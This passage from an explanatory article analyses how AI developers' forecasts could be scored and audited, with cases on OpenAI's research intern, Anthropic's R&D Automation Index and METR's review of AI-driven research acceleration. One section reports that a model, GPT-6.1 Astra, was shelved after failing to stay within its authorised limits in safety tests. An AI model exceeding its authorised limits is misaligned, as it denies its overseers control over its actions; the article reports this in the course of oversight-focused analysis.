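On average this equals $(r-q)^2$. In the example where publicity moves the probability to $0.4 + 0.3r$, the best report is therefore the honest one, 57.1%. Individual grades can be better than 0, the average grade for a perfect forecast. For example, if a developer forecasts 70% and the event happens in six cases out of ten, its grade is −0.017. These deviations average out over many forecasts.

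The formula needs at least two cases for each decision, and many more to give a reliable grade. A grader could use it to score forecasts of how often a model's filters will block an attack, but not a forecast of the first human-level AI's arrival, which will happen only once. The formula also doesn't correct for outside stakes. A developer that gains $B$ from each unit of stated probability, and can't affect the outcome, will still overstate the probability by $B/(2w)$.

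Boeken and colleagues also discuss an older method, in which the decision maker leaves some chance of choosing every option and the grader divides each score by that chance. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, the score for its forecast counts 20 times as much, which makes up for how rarely that forecast can be tested. But the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and nobody should release a dangerous AI model just to preserve the incentive for honest forecasts.

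### Scoring developers against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making forecasters compete, so that one's gain is always another's loss, and shows that this removes their incentive to influence the decision. If two equally well-informed forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, a more predictable decision raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering towards it.

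Subtracting the error of a public reference forecast can have a similar effect, but only if the reference is good. In the example with $q = 0.4 + 0.3r$, the developer's error at the best report becomes

$$r - q = 0.3\,(r - r_0)$$

where $r_0$ is a reference that someone fixed before the developer published. If the reference is the honest 57.1%, then the developer's best report is also 57.1%. If the reference is 70%, the best report is 47.5% and the true probability is about 54%. The developer now gains by moving the truth away from the reference.

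Developers often know things about their unreleased systems that rivals and markets don't, so reference forecasts about those systems will tend to be poor. A developer with better information than its rivals can gain by steering towards the outcomes where that information gives it the largest lead.

### Audits

An auditor could check whether the developer reported what it believed, without waiting for the outcome. Chan gives the example of investigators who subpoena documents from a financial institution to find out whether it misreported an economic figure. In Chan's main example, the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between the reported probability and the original one.

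Adding such an audit to a proper scoring rule reduces exaggeration but generally doesn't remove it. In the example where the best report is 62.5% instead of 57.1%, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap lowers the best report to 58.7%. A penalty five times as large lowers it to 57.5%. A small exaggeration always improves the developer's expected score, even after the penalty, because the penalty is almost zero while the event already becomes a little more predictable.

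Chan therefore suggests paying forecasters a fixed salary and relying on the audit alone. Forecasters then gain nothing by exaggerating, so their best report is an honest one. But a forecaster with outside stakes would still exaggerate, and a fixed salary doesn't reward anyone for working out a better forecast.

Chan also points out that the model assumes the auditor can tell how far a report is from the original probability. An auditor who knew that probability wouldn't need the forecast. It also isn't always clear what counts as manipulation. In Chan's model of forecasts that undermine themselves, an event may have a 90% chance before anyone publishes a forecast and only a 64% chance after someone publishes "90%". A forecaster who allows for her own influence would say about 78%, which would be accurate once published, but an audit based on the original probability would penalise her.

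An auditor of an AI company could instead compare the published forecast with the company's internal ones, without having to know the true probability. This check can take place soon after publication, so its penalty doesn't fade with lead time. Suppose the audit penalises the squared gap between the two forecasts and the developer gives this penalty the weight $w$, with no discount. The distortion from outside stakes becomes

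$$\frac{B}{2w\,(1 + d^{\,T})}$$

With the table's numbers, the distortion is 1.1 points at one year instead of 2.5, and 1.8 points at ten years instead of 19. The company could respond by not writing down its forecasts, or by writing them with the auditor in mind. Such an audit would probably work best on forecasts that the company needs for its own planning, such as how many chips to order.

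## How have developers' own forecasts been graded, and what would a fair test require?

AI companies often announce when they expect their systems to reach a milestone, and usually it is the company or its chief executive who later decides whether the announcement came true. Most of these announcements give no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. These are some of the best documented:

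| Forecast | Made | Due | Lead time | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's error at the end of training | Early in training | End of training | Months | OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June–September 2025 | 3–6 months | Amodei, for Anthropic's code |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About 2 years | Nobody yet |
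| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | About 10 months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | 29 months | Nobody yet |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder: an AI fully trains its successor | May 2026 | End of 2028 | About 32 months | Nobody yet |

### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (AI chips). He said OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it. The Decoder reported that at the same event the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research.

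On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and doesn't mention GPUs or how much research should speed up. As Gear Live pointed out in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

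Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI itself warned that these numbers probably overstate how much research as a whole is speeding up.

The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success generally became more common between January and July, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all the tasks in that group without help, whatever their overall success rate. A grader who expected an intern to finish most day-long tasks alone would have ruled against OpenAI. The published definition allows any amount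 of help, so OpenAI could rule in its own favour. (The figure covers six months, so it may understate what agents could do by September.)

The March 2028 target is also hard to grade. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that part of the goal is to "define what that means". In October 2025 The Decoder reported the target as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing one that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI may have good safety reasons for keeping people in charge, but a system could meet the second description and fail the first, so a grader has to know which one counts.

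### Amodei on code and powerful AI

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) mentioned the forecast that September, just as the six months ended. In October Amodei said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

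He hadn't specified whose code he meant, and the choice matters a lot:

| Measure in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic in May that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| New code at Google that AI generated | 50% |
| Public commits (saved changes) on GitHub made with Claude Code | 4.5% |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The GitHub figure counts only one company's tool, so the total for all AI tools must be higher. Reported figures differ even for Anthropic's own code, since The Decoder put the share at over 90% in its headline about the same essay.

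Amodei's figure of 90% in October 2025 probably measured something different from the figure of a little over 80% the following May. He may have been counting code that Claude drafted rather than code that Anthropic merged. If both figures used the same measure, Claude's share of the code at Anthropic fell between those dates.

His forecast was too fast on the merged-code measure. Claude's share was in the low single digits in February 2025. If it was 3% in March, a straight line to 90% in September would have passed 80% after 5.3 months, but Anthropic reported that level only after 14 months. The pace ratio is therefore about 0.4, or somewhat higher if Claude passed 80% before May. Scoring the forecast as a simple miss would hide the large increase in Claude's share over those 14 months.

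His forecasts of powerful AI are harder to grade. In October 2024 he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities. That forecast could prove wrong, but Anthropic gave no probability and did not say who would judge the result. In 2026 Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" over the next two years but did not say how to measure it.

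Clark's forecast is easier to score. He gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If he meant exactly 60%, his Brier score will be 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone will still have to decide how much human involvement "fully" permits.

### An index rated by the models it measures

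In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. People can forecast the index's future values, and Anthropic would then supply the outcomes used to grade those forecasts.

The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August.

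Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The low February figure is somewhat reassuring, because models that often misclassified human-led work as Claude-led would have produced a figure above 1%. But models could more easily misclassify work that Claude does under close human direction, and such work has probably become more common since.

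Forecasts based on the index also depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Todd's extrapolation, which has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) Outside raters could check a random sample of the underlying records each time Anthropic updates the index.

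### An outside ruling on Anthropic

METR has already examined another of Anthropic's measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the two conditions for meeting it in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

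In early November 2026, in the document US companies file before listing their shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

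METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

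We can't settle this from the benchmark estimate alone. If we treat the interval as a log-normal distribution for the speedup, the chance that the true factor exceeds two is 37% when the distribution is centred on 1.9 and 56% when it is centred on the middle of the interval. METR's baseline, the period before October 2025, may also differ from the policy's.

Because the rule includes the words "or expect", Anthropic could meet the threshold before progress has actually doubled, if it expects that to happen. An outside judge therefore has to see the company's internal forecasts. METR had access to "forecasts of a future model's metrics", benchmark scores for unreleased models, and about 15 staff interviews.

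Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's conclusions depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

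An outside review by METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Staff surveys still give much higher numbers than other evidence. By autumn, employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Individual productivity can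 rise faster than overall progress because experiments also need computing power, so the survey answers can't replace a measurement of overall progress.

### Earlier forecasts by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a more gradable forecast when it trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its technical report describes how it predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI first trained much smaller models, then fitted this curve to their results:

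$$L(C) = aC^{\,b} + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computation used in training. The constant $b$ is negative, so the loss falls as computation grows, but never below $c$. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any early results from the run, and it was accurate.

The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some abilities were harder to forecast. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

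The loss forecast used a numerical measure and a known amount of computation. It was, in effect, conditional on OpenAI's earlier decision about how large a model to train. But OpenAI graded its own forecast and published it only after the result was known, so the public might never have heard about a failed prediction.

For a 2024 paper on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would reach given scores on its tests. The tests covered persuasion, cybersecurity, and models' ability to spread copies of themselves and reason about themselves. The forecasters were independent of DeepMind, but the company had designed the tests and would have to run them again to supply the outcomes.

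Developers still predict the performance of future models, as METR's access to Anthropic's forecasts shows. If they published those forecasts in sealed form and opened them once the model was finished, they would produce a much better track record than interviews with chief executives do.

### When the developer's decision settles the question

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal safety tests.

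Suppose an outsider had given an October release an 85% chance. The cancellation leaves her with a Brier score of 0.72, but that doesn't reveal what she got wrong. She might have reached 85% in this way:

| Her forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails its safety tests | 10% | 0.81 |
| OpenAI releases it in October, if it fails | 40% | 0.16 |
| OpenAI releases it in October, if it passes | 90% | Can't be scored |

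The overall chance is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.85$. She was mainly wrong about the model, and fairly good at predicting how the company would respond to a failed test. An OpenAI manager who had already seen the test results could have forecast the cancellation almost perfectly without being any better at forecasting AI.

Forecasting a different quantity can reduce the effect of a developer's own decisions on the score. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models after finding evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, it assigned 59.2% less computing power to experiments with those models, but shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. The decision would have made a forecast of Astra's computing use badly wrong, but would have barely affected a forecast of the total across all models.

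### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers for forecasts. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

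The Code is voluntary and doesn't set a scoring rule. If a company gives a probability distribution, a grader can score it before a model reaches the higher tier, using a version of the log score or CRPS that handles unfinished cases. A bare range such as "2027 to 2029" can't be scored properly because the company hasn't said how confident it is. Companies also define their own tiers, so an outsider would have to check whether a model had reached one.

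In their own frameworks, companies mostly promise to act when a model reaches a threshold, not to forecast well. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is a partial exception. OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, and has promised to keep publishing such data even if no law requires it. Neither commitment includes grading past forecasts.

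Securities law covers some of the same statements, and Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. A 1995 US law generally prevents investors from suing a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings or if they can't prove the company knew it was false. The law doesn't protect statements made in an initial public offering, but courts may still excuse forecasts that carry specific warnings.

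Courts have also found it misleading to warn that something "may" happen when the company knew it already had. Whether that could apply to "may imminently meet" depends on what Anthropic knew and how it interprets its own threshold, and METR's interval extends both below and above two. These laws punish companies for misleading investors, not for poor calibration. They may discourage useful forecasts, because a lawyer will feel safer with "may" than with "70% by March".

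### Employees on prediction markets

A market price can serve as the outsiders' forecast, but developers' employees may be trading in the same market. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI's policies forbid this, and US derivatives rules prohibit some trading on misappropriated information.

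Insider trading can make a market more accurate but less useful for grading the developer. In the earlier example of a December release, outsiders said 60% and the company correctly said 95%, which gave the company an expected advantage of 0.12 in Brier score. If employees' trades had raised the market price to 90%, the advantage would have been only 0.0025. The company would have seemed to know almost nothing that the public didn't, because the price would already have reflected what its employees knew.

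Employees can also influence the outcome, for example by delaying a release they have bet against. A grader should therefore use a panel of forecasters who disclose any ties to the company. If only a market is available, the price before the company made its decision is a better reference than the latest price.

### A grading procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure for developers' forecasts:

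1. Before the developer makes its forecast, write down the test, the success rate required, the amount of human help allowed and the deadline. The developer then gives a probability.
2. Choose an outside resolver and guarantee it access. The developer may redact evidence but not the ruling, and the resolver states which parts of the ruling rest on redacted evidence.
3. Have outsiders forecast the same question before they see the developer's answer, and again afterwards.
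4. Ask separately about anything the developer can decide, and give no credit for skill on those questions.
5. Ask for conditional forecasts for the most important decisions.
6. Register every forecast in advance and publish all the results, including failures.

Companies have agreed to some of the access a fair test needs. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could decide whether forecasts came true, provided that Anthropic can't replace them after a ruling it dislikes.

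### Testing the procedure on the March 2028 goal

OpenAI's automated researcher is a good test case because there is still time to settle the forecast's wording. One possible version is that by 31 March 2028 an OpenAI system will complete at least 20 of 40 research projects with no human help after the first instruction. Each project would take a skilled researcher about a month. Outside experts would choose the projects after the system's training ended, and would grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them.

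This version is closer to the 2025 goal of full autonomy than to the supervised researcher that OpenAI described in 2026. If OpenAI prefers the supervised researcher, the question could allow a fixed number of hours of supervision per project, but it is important to choose now.

OpenAI might also decide to pause such work for safety reasons, so the forecasts should separate the pause from the capability. The numbers here are invented:

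| Question | OpenAI | Outsiders before seeing OpenAI's forecast | Outsiders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI avoid a pause of six months or more? | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Does the system pass, if there is no such pause? | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Does the system pass, if there is one? | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose OpenAI doesn't pause and the system passes. On the second question, OpenAI scores 0.16 and the outsiders' first forecast scores 0.42, so OpenAI is ahead by 0.26. The outsiders' second forecast scores 0.25, so reading OpenAI's forecast improved their score by 0.17. If the system fails instead, OpenAI is behind by 0.24, and reading its forecast made the outsiders' score worse by 0.13. In either case, the resolver would publish the result for the first question separately and cancel the third.

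One question is weak evidence, because even if 60% is exactly right, OpenAI will lose to the outsiders 40% of the time. It would take about 60 independent questions like this one for its expected lead to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A grader would therefore need many smaller forecasts along the way, such as quarterly scores on shorter projects. These mostly follow one trend, so the grader would also have to account for their not being independent.

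The procedure can't stop OpenAI from choosing whichever decision makes its forecast easier to get right. Conditional forecasts don't remove that problem when the forecaster is also the decision maker. But the procedure would put the decision on record, so if OpenAI cancelled the project and then claimed credit for forecasting its absence, everyone could see why the forecast came true.

### How much should a developer's knowledge count?

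Developers have information that outsiders lack. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that it hadn't released, according to The Indian Express. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and Zvi argues that without them people could still claim that the rate of progress hadn't changed. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's published figure was closer than Greenblatt's forecast, although Greenblatt made his earlier and with less information.

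Conflicts of interest can push a developer's claims in either direction. OpenAI ruled that it had met an ambitious research goal, while Anthropic's public report understated an acceleration that could have put the company over its own safety threshold. Both are consistent with companies preferring to meet their goals and avoid crossing thresholds that invite scrutiny, but two cases can't establish a pattern. A company may also send the public several messages at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown while OpenAI published its progress. So readers can't correct developers' forecasts simply by assuming they are too optimistic.

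Whether a developer's extra knowledge outweighs its conflicts of interest depends on the lead time. Suppose outsiders' forecasts are typically off by 15 percentage points, which adds 0.0225 to their expected Brier score. In the earlier example, the distortion from a developer's outside stakes added only 0.0006 at one year but about 0.035 at ten. The developer would therefore score better than the outsiders at one year but worse at ten, even if it knew the true probability both times, which is a very generous assumption at ten years.

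Under the same assumptions, auditing internal forecasts would cut the ten-year distortion from 19 points to 1.8, and the developer would score better than an outsider at both ranges. Until such audits exist, it makes sense to give a developer's forecast of its next model more weight than an outsider's, but to give its forecast of the 2030s no more weight than that of an equally informed person with no commercial interest.
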